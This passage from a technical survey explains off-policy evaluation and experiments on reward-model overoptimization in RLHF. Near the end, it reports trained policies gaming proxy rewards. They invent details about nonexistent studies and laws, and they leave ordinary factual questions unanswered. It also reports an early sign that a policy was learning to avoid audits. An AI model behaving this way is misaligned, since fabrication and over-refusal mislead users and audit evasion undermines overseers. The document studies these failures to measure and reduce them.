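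The cancellation in the derivation also requires overlap. The extreme case of missing overlap is a deterministic logging policy, which always takes the same action in a given situation. Suppose the doctors had operated on every large stone and no small ones, and we want to estimate how surgery for everyone would do. Surgery succeeds for 73 percent of large stones. IPS would give 36 percent, effectively counting every small stone as a failure. The self-normalized form would give 73 percent because it effectively treats small stones like large ones. The direct method's estimate would depend on how its model extrapolated to small stones. Without further assumptions, the true success rate could be anywhere from 36 percent, if surgery on small stones always fails, to 87 percent, if it always works. A million more patients treated by the same rule would barely narrow this range.

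A language model that always gives its most probable response has the same problem. Its logs can be used to evaluate another policy only on prompts where both give the same response. Adding a little randomness to the logging policy restores overlap, but rare actions then get very large weights. A common remedy is *clipping*, which replaces any logging probability below a threshold with the threshold. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2025) shows that clipping can favor the wrong action even with unlimited data. Suppose the logging policy takes action A half of the time, with an average reward of 0.5, and action B once in 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.9. With a threshold of 1 percent, the estimate for A stays at 0.5 and the one for B falls to 0.09.

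A hidden confounder breaks all four estimators. If the hospital hadn't recorded stone size, only the last row of the table would be available. The outcome model and the logging probabilities would both match the records perfectly, but every estimate would be 78 percent. The doubly robust estimator would fail too, because it only protects against errors in fitting the recorded variables.

The derivation also assumes q is the same under both policies, which performative effects make false. Suppose a navigation app sends a random 1 percent of drivers down a side street and they take 10 minutes. All four estimators would predict 10 minutes for sending everyone that way. The records can't show the jam that would follow, because the app never sent more than a few drivers there at once. A chatbot's users might also change what they ask, or how they rate answers, once they get used to a new model.

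For IPS and the doubly robust estimator to stay unbiased, the target policy must also not depend on the records used to evaluate it, as Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. If developers compare policies on the same records and pick the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high by chance, as in the best-of-100 example. They can avoid this bias by evaluating the chosen policy on records they set aside beforehand.

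More accurate estimators don't necessarily lead to better policies either. Aouali and Sakhi compared ways of learning a policy on three recommendation datasets with between 60,000 and a million items. Objectives based on value estimates were hard to optimize and sensitive to training settings. Simpler objectives that reward a policy for giving high probability to successful logged actions were very poor estimates of value but produced better policies.

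### How many records the weights leave

Even when all these assumptions hold, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this as the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. If every outcome has variance σ², the weighted average Σwr/Σw has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

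m = (Σw)² / Σw²

Since the weights average about 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. The 350 patients who had kidney stone surgery are equivalent to about 256 equally weighted patients. For evaluating a best-of-256 policy, 10,000 responses from the original model are equivalent to about 78 equally weighted responses. The mean squared weight also appeared in the limit on how far a proxy can diverge from the true reward, so the policies for which a reward model is least reliable are also the hardest to evaluate from old records.

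Now consider a policy that takes many actions in a row. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens in between. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel, and the weight of the sequence is the product of the weights of its actions:

w₁:ₕ = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₕ

A language model's response is a sequence like this, with tokens as the actions. Treating the whole response as one action wouldn't help, because its probability is still the product of its tokens' probabilities.

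Suppose each token is a choice between two options that π₀ considers equally likely, and π gives one of them 55 percent. The weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared weight is

½ · 1.1² + ½ · 0.9² = 1.01

This slight change reduces the effective sample size by about 1 percent for one token. But if a response has 1,000 independent tokens, the mean squared weight of the whole response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. About 21,000 logged responses then provide as much information as one response from the new model, and a million provide as much as about 48. At 2,000 tokens, it would take about 440 million logged responses to match one from the new model.

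The loss can be hard to notice. Half of these 1,000-token responses have a weight below about 0.007, and the heaviest responses, roughly one in 1,000, account for half of the total weight. A sample of 100 would probably contain none of these. Its weights would look less unequal than they are, so an effective sample size calculated from the sample would be far too high.

We can avoid some of this waste when rewards arrive along the way. A reward at step t can't depend on later actions, so it needs only the first t weights. This *step-wise* form doesn't help when the only reward is a rating at the end of a response.

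Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by working backwards from the last step. Let Q̂(s, a) be a prediction of all the reward still to come after taking action a in state s, and let V̂(s) be its average over the actions that π would take. The estimate from step t onwards is

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · (rₜ + DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

This is the one-step formula with "the reward now plus the estimate for the rest" as the outcome. They tested it on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, using 5,000 sequences of up to 100 steps. With the best split of the data between fitting Q̂ and estimating the value, it was more accurate than ordinary or self-normalized weighting for all four target policies. But the correction terms still contain products of weights, so the improvement depends on how accurate Q̂ is.

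### Replacing the product with other assumptions

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the product of weights is unnecessary. An agent moves around a circle of positions, each with its own reward. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 60 percent of the time and the target policy moves counterclockwise 60 percent of the time. Over 100 moves, the mean squared product of weights is about 5 million. But by symmetry, both policies spend the same share of their time at each position in the long run, so weighting each move by its own ratio is enough to estimate the target policy's average reward. The mean squared weight is then 1.17, however long the agent runs.

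In general, this *marginalized* weight is the action's ratio multiplied by a visit ratio, which is how often the target policy visits the state divided by how often the logging policy does. Nobody knows the visit ratio in advance because it depends on the environment. Liu and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm that looks for ratios that satisfy a balance condition in every state. Under this condition, a state's visit ratio must equal the previous state's visit ratio multiplied by the action's ratio, averaged over all the logged moves that end in that state.

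The method makes three assumptions that multiplying weights along a sequence does not. The current state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, the environment's rules must stay the same over time, and the logging policy must visit every state. The first is the main obstacle for text. If the state is everything written so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to it, and Jiang and Li show that the marginalized weight then equals the full product of weights along the sequence. The marginalized weight can be smaller only if a shorter summary of the conversation is enough to predict what follows, and anyone who uses such a summary has to justify it.

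Other researchers simplify the action or the outcome. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, by Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues, discusses an estimator that replaces each action with a description, such as a product's category, and weights the descriptions. The estimator is unbiased if the action affects the outcome only through the description. Describing a chatbot's responses by length and topic would violate this condition if users also cared about accuracy.

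Importance weights can add unnecessary noise. If the choice of action makes no difference to the outcome, for instance, a plain average of the logged outcomes is already correct. Taufiq and colleagues instead weight each outcome by the average importance weight of the records with that outcome. They prove that the resulting estimate never has a higher variance than IPS if the weights are known exactly. In practice, developers have to learn the weights from data. With a yes-or-no outcome, estimating the weight for "yes" from the same records gives exactly the IPS estimate. The method helps most when a smooth curve can relate weights to outcomes, or when there are plenty of other records to learn the weights from.

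Developers can also avoid weights by learning a *value function*, the Q̂ of the sequential formula. They fit it to the last step first, then use its predictions as targets for the step before, and so on back to the start. This assumes that the chosen type of model can represent the true values and that errors don't grow as they pass from step to step. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, combine value functions with visit ratios. Their estimator approaches the right answer as data accumulate if either the estimated value function or the estimated ratios approach their true values.

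A simulator can run any policy as many times as needed. Its predictions have low variance, but Jiang and Li warn that the bias of a fitted simulator is generally hard to measure from the data. They had records of a fundraising campaign that couldn't show how a new policy would have done, so they fitted a simulator and treated its predictions as the truth. This is a fair way to compare estimators with each other, but it doesn't test the simulator.

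Records can still show that a simulator is wrong. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, derives limits on the outcomes of a series of decisions and checks whether a simulator's predictions fall inside them. The limits hold whatever the hidden confounding. In the clinic that hid its patients' ages, the records placed the success rate of one treatment between 30 and 50 percent. They would rule out a simulator that predicted 60 percent but not one that predicted 45 percent, even though the true rate was 30.

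### Limits of the problem and limits of the estimator

Some of these difficulties come from the estimator, and others from the problem itself. IPS is sensitive to a constant added to every rating, and self-normalization removes that sensitivity. The exploding product on the circle also comes from the estimator, since a much better estimate is possible from the same records. Missing overlap and hidden confounding are limits of the problem, because two worlds can produce identical records and still differ in the value of the new policy.

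Jiang and Li show when the product of weights belongs to the problem as well. They consider unbiased estimators, which are right on average, and assume nothing that would link different histories to each other. The state is the whole history, there are finitely many possible observations and actions, and the reward comes at the end. For n records, they prove that

variance ≥ (1/n) · Σₜ average of [(w₁ · … · wₜ₋₁)² · (variance in value from what happens next)]

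The limit counts each piece of randomness in the environment in proportion to the squared weight of everything that came before it. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect value function reaches this limit, so no unbiased method can improve on that estimator without further assumptions.

When a language model writes a single response, the only randomness outside the model is in which prompt arrives and how a person rates the finished response. The rating comes last, so its variance is multiplied by the squared weight of the whole response. Suppose every response in the 1,000-token example has a 50% chance of approval. Estimating the approval rate with a standard error of 5 points would take 100 ratings of the new model's responses, or about 2.1 million ratings of the old model's. Using a reward model can reduce the number of ratings needed by relying on the assumption that similar responses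 earn similar ratings, but the estimate is biased if that assumption fails.

Kallus and Uehara calculate how much an assumption about the environment can help with evaluation. They study processes with no fixed end, in which each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than 1. If the environment's rules can change over time, accurate evaluation is possible when the largest weights grow more slowly than γ shrinks later rewards. Otherwise it is sometimes impossible. In the token example, a weight can grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, so γ would have to be below about 0.91, and a reward 25 steps away would count for less than a tenth of an immediate one. If the rules stay fixed and the current state is sufficient to predict the next, evaluation is possible even when the policies differ substantially. A single long sequence can be enough if the visit ratios stay bounded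 and the effect of the starting state gradually fades.

Even with good features, the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that evaluating a policy over H steps with d features can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, even if the values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. In ordinary regression, a linear model needs a number of examples that grows only modestly with d, provided that the examples cover every direction in which the features can vary.

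The proof uses a small environment that, with 20 features, has ten ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data contain only the ordinary states. The special state's feature vector is the sum of ten ordinary feature vectors divided by √10, which keeps it the same length as the others. If each ordinary state has value v under the relevant action, then by linearity the special state has value 10v/√10, or about 3.2v. That action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step, so values grow by a factor of about 3.2 with each step back from the end.

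The only informative data are the rewards at the last step, which are +1 or −1. Over ten steps, the policy's value is 0 if +1 comes up 50 percent of the time and 1 if it comes up 50.0005 percent of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes about ten billion samples, whatever algorithm is used and however it uses the features.

The special states never appear in the data, so there is no overlap in the usual sense. The proof shows that a weaker condition, covering every feature, isn't enough. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions, either of which makes the problem manageable. One is that the data resemble what the target policy would produce. The other is a stronger requirement on the features called *policy completeness*, which means that computing the current step's values from any linear guess about the next step's values gives another linear function. They also note that developers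 can find a good policy with a number of samples polynomial in d and H if they can run new policies and observe the results, which old records don't allow.

### Hidden confounding over many decisions

The assumption of no hidden confounding must hold at every decision in a series. Given the recorded history, the logged action must be unrelated to what would have happened under each alternative. Statisticians call this *sequential ignorability*. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) argues that this assumption almost always fails when the logging policy is unknown. Doctors, for example, respond to how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and much of this never reaches the electronic record.

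If hidden information can affect decisions without limit, the records don't determine the value of a new policy. Analysts can instead assume a limit on its influence and calculate the worst case, as with the kidney stones, but the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If hidden information makes the true probability of each logged action 10 percent higher than the estimate, the weight is off by a factor of 1.1 after one decision and 6.7 after twenty.

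Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where the confounder affects only one decision. One of their examples is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When a patient arrives at the hospital, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the first antibiotics, and may also affect survival. They assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and of therapy for autistic children, their method gave useful worst-case limits on a policy's performance. It could also show how strong the confounding would have to be to change which policy looked best. A more naive calculation gave limits so wide that almost any confounding would have overturned the comparison, but this was a weakness of the calculation, not the data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement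 Learning* (2020) develops a similar approach for processes with no fixed end.

A language model's sampling can't depend on facts missing from its input, but people often make some of the decisions in a deployed system. If customer-service staff choose which of a model's drafts to send, they may use what they heard on the phone. That information would then be a hidden confounder at every turn, even if the company had recorded every token probability exactly.

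## Experiments: optimizing a reward model when the true reward is known

Company logs don't contain the correct value of a new policy, so a bad estimate can go unnoticed. Experiments with a gold reward model avoid this problem because the researchers choose the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced this design in 2022, when human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements it needed.

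Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They sampled pairs of responses from a starting policy and labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimized a policy against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

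The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and a larger b means an earlier decline. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 point with about 150 candidates and return to zero with about 24 million. Best-of-n makes it hard to optimize too far because the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

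Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Normally distributed error that is unrelated to quality can't explain the decline, because in the earlier best-of-100 example it halved the gain but never reversed it. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion,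 but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit another. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score.

### The gold model is also a predictor

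A gold model and its proxy are both neural networks trained on similar text, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges. Their design also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. If people choose a response that only looks correct, a gold model trained on their choices will also score it highly.

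Some researchers check the gold model against other judges. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of two gold models, which agreed with each other on 91 percent of test pairs. Two language models from an unrelated family agreed with the combined score on 85 and 86 percent. These outside judges were also models, and each disagreed with the "true" preference on about one pair in seven.

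When questions have known answers, no learned gold model is needed. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50 to 7 percent. The model had mostly stopped answering. Its responses grew to fill the 256-token limit, and the share with an answer in the required form fell from 90 to 11 percent. This confirms that training on a proxy can lower the true reward when the true reward is simply whether the answer is correct. But this proxy ignored correctness, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about reward models trained on preferences.

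Nobody reacts to the policy in any of these experiments, and a gold model gives a response the same score before and after training. The experiments therefore measure the proxy's errors but not performative effects.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

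r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the usual reward-model loss and adjusts the policy itself to fit the comparisons.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate again rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d. People had supplied the training labels, so some of the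 decline may reflect their disagreement with GPT-4.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example of three possible responses, A, B and C. One recorded comparison prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and none involves C. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, a policy minimizes the DPO loss whether it gives A and B 50 percent each or gives them 1 percent each and C 98 percent. The data don't determine how often the policy should choose C, and in small simulations training did move probability towards responses that, like C, appeared in no comparison.

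Reinforcement learning would at least sample C and score it, although the score might be wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a theorem that makes this difference precise. To guarantee the best policy, methods like DPO need data that cover the responses of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's responses.

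### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developers have M comparisons, and they can use them however they like to choose a policy whose average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. The starting policy takes no account of reward. The new policy's average gain then satisfies

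gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives a limit from K and another from M. For the limit from K, let R be the reward of the chosen response and μ the average reward. A general inequality about KL divergence implies that, for any positive number t,

t · gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the starting policy)

R is normal under the starting policy, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

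M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the largest of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N) on average.

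A simple strategy comes close to both limits. The developers choose √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy randomly draws about e^K of the responses relevant to it and returns the highest-ranked. As the data and the budget grow, the policy's gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √(2M) is half of log 2M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The same result holds when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise.

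Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for a range of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

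For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks. Replacing √(log M) with √M reduced this to 80 percent, and replacing it with M reduced it to 57 percent. The √(log M) formula also explained at least 94.7 percent of the variation for the larger proxies, for a second optimization method, and for noisy labels that reversed a third of the preferences.

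The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two functions have a correlation of about 0.999 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so they are hard to distinguish in an experiment on this scale, though statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless. Returns diminish quickly either way. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the theoretical limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

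Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling M, the number of comparisons, justifies adding about 0.7 to K, whatever p is. In best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so doubling the comparisons justifies doubling the number of candidates too. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers would still have to measure which budget works well at one dataset size before they could scale it to others.

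The evidence doesn't fully support this advice. The fits concern how high the gold score can get, not whether the best K grows with log M. The theorem also doesn't predict that the gold score will fall. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and with such a proxy a larger budget never hurts. The theorem treats responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about any other response. In the experiment, however, the proxies scored newly sampled responses to new prompts, so all of the gain came from generalization. The formula fits well, but possibly for a different reason from the one in the proof. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, and they list both as future work.

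### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to make better use of a fixed set of comparisons. They treat overoptimization as *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Covariate shift causes lasting errors when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere, so the best setting depends on which responses matter.

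Suppose quality rises with length up to 500 words and falls after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If most of the old responses are 100 to 400 words long, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, no matter how many comparisons there are. Once the policy writes 600 to 900 words, the best-fitting line for its responses slopes downwards. If a few of the old responses were that long, the developers could find the new slope by giving those responses more weight.

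The method does this with importance weights. Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is

w = [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] · [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

After a round of reinforcement learning, Ackermann and colleagues compute these weights for the original comparisons and retrain the reward model. They then start another round, in which the KL penalty measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one. The procedure needs no new responses or labels. In their main experiments, they used three rounds and measured how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

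| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. The large gap for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a poor baseline, since DPO reached 64.8 percent with that model. With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. The procedure clearly works better than the standard one in these tests, but importance weighting may not be the reason.

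Raw importance weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them. In the language experiments, the weight they actually used was

[w / (0.9 + 0.1·w)]^0.001

The fraction can't exceed 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, so a comparison with a raw weight of a trillion counts only 0.23 percent more than one with a raw weight of 1. A comparison with a raw weight of one trillionth still counts 97 percent as much as one with a raw weight of 1, and only a raw weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹ would reduce that to half. Even with two chatbot responses of the maximum length, 106 tokens each, the new policy would have to make every token about 26 times less likely than the old policy did to produce a weight that small.

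The flattened weights are nearly uniform. If the logarithms of the raw weights had a standard deviation of 50, the effective sample size after flattening would be more than 99 percent of the actual sample size. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as roughly taking a geometric mean of the token ratios. For two 106-token responses, a geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005, nearly five times the one they used.

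Changing the exponent had no clear effect either. In single runs with two rounds, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the standard method. If better weighting caused the improvement, we might expect some trend across the exponents.

The ablations, which test parts of the method separately, suggest another explanation. In one run, the standard method scored 59.6 percent and the full method 71.7. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised the score to 67.5 percent, about two-thirds of the full improvement. A weaker penalty around the original policy also helped, but less than the full method.

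That leaves about 4 points, which isn't much more than the variation between runs. Reweighting might account for them, but so might retraining. A new reward model fitted to the same comparisons would make somewhat different mistakes, and the policy would lose whatever it had gained by exploiting the old model's mistakes. The ablations don't include retraining with equal weights, which would separate the two explanations.

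The evidence for the theory is stronger in a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions and a very simple reward model, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights. Standard training stalled, while retraining with the weights led to a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. The language results support the procedure as a whole, but they are weak evidence that it works because it corrects for covariate shift.

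### What the other remedies assume

The rationale for a KL penalty is that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

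Wang and colleagues found that a penalty can keep the gold score from falling without preventing the policy from exploiting the proxy. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies built on models from the same two families. At the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. The gold score leveled off and hardly fell, except in a run with a weaker penalty, where it dropped 0.07 standard deviations from its peak.

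The average gold score also did not reflect some strange behavior. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 to 95 percent before this training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented far fewer, but they left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two proxies had learned from the same pool of gold-labeled comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs, at 79.8 percent, so their accuracy could not be used to predict which failure each would produce.

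*Ensembles* average the scores of several reward models, assuming that the models make different mistakes. In the best-of-100 example, where quality and error vary equally, half of the winning score is error. If we average five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.6, and error makes up 38 percent of the winning score. With an unlimited number of models, it would still make up 33 percent. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so adding more of them can't remove the mistakes they share.

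*Pessimism* means lowering a response's score when there is little evidence for it, for example by subtracting a measure of how much an ensemble disagrees. It assumes that developers can tell where the proxy is unreliable. If every model in the ensemble overrates the same response, their scores agree and the penalty is small. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward model succeeds, provided that the data cover the right responses. Pessimism also penalizes good responses that are new.

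Two methods use extra information to adjust the proxy or the optimizer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations during training. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The method assumes that the activations differ when a policy is exploiting the proxy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models when generating responses, and sets their weights using a small sample of prompts for which the gold reward is available. It assumes that this sample resembles the prompts the system will face later.

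Fresh labels make the weakest assumption about the proxy, because people judge the new policy's own responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and every round follows the same curve, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

At the distance d where a single round's gain peaks, that gain is b·d, and splitting that distance into k rounds multiplies it by 1 + log k. Two rounds would increase the gain by 69 percent and four by 139 percent. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter ones. It also assumes that a and b don't change, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which additional rounds brought diminishing benefits.

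Developers can also spread gold labels throughout training. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of responses, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant by making penalties smaller when audits were more frequent. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large penalties did barely better than no audits. Part of the benefit may come from having ten times as many gold scores. When they instead audited responses that one proxy scored much higher than another, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

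A checker can even perform worse on fresh data. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers tasks with two requirements, such as a math answer that must be correct and in the right format. Suppose developers judge a format checker by how well it separates successful responses from failures of any kind. In one experiment, 96 percent of the failures after training had the right format. Even a perfect format checker can't distinguish those from successes, so its discrimination would be 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

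Developers who saw that number might retrain the checker on the policy's latest responses, which contain hardly any format errors. In a study using electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that this kind of retraining made a checker worse at catching failures from other models and led to more violations of the requirement the checker was meant to enforce. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented both problems.

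## Experiments: reward models built on causal assumptions

Penalties, ensembles and audits can limit the damage from a reward model's mistakes without explaining them. A causal approach starts with assumptions about how the preference data arose, and aims to train a reward model whose scores depend only on the features that make people prefer a response.

### How preference data mislead

A response's length, tone and content vary together, partly because a thorough answer usually takes more words. Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one thorough response and one thin one. People don't care about length and choose the thorough response 80 percent of the time, but the thorough response is longer in 90 percent of pairs. A reward model can measure length exactly, but from the content, it identifies the more thorough response only 75 percent of the time.

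If the errors in that reading are unrelated to length, the best predictor adds the log odds from the two clues. Length contributes log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the reading of the content log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. Length outweighs content, so the model always picks the longer response. Its choices match people's on 74 percent of pairs, compared with 80 percent for a perfect judge of content. Training on more pairs from the same source wouldn't change the weights. But if a new policy pads its thin answers until they are longer than the thorough ones, the model's choices will match people's on only 20 percent of pairs.

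In this example, the data correctly show how people react to whole responses and obscure only the effect of length. Confounding by the user is a separate problem that arises when people write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them. Expertise is then a confounder, and a reward model could wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon.

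### What a reward model needs from its data

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* treats the prompt and two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Recorded choices reveal what people in general would choose if three assumptions hold:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make if assigned those texts.
- *Unconfoundedness*: there are no hidden confounders.
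- *Positivity*: this is overlap, applied to every combination of prompt and responses.

If people's aims affect both their prompts and their choices, developers have to adjust for those aims, as in back-door adjustment. Positivity is unrealistic for text because there are so many possible responses. The framework therefore assumes that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects preferences, and that every combination of these features can appear. A reward model could then use old responses to judge a new one with the same features, but it would first have to learn those features.

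One experiment tested what happens when two features usually vary together. It used responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which have scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. The reward models received only the texts and the resulting preferences. Each model was trained on 15,000 pairs of responses, in which the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following had a chosen correlation.

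| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

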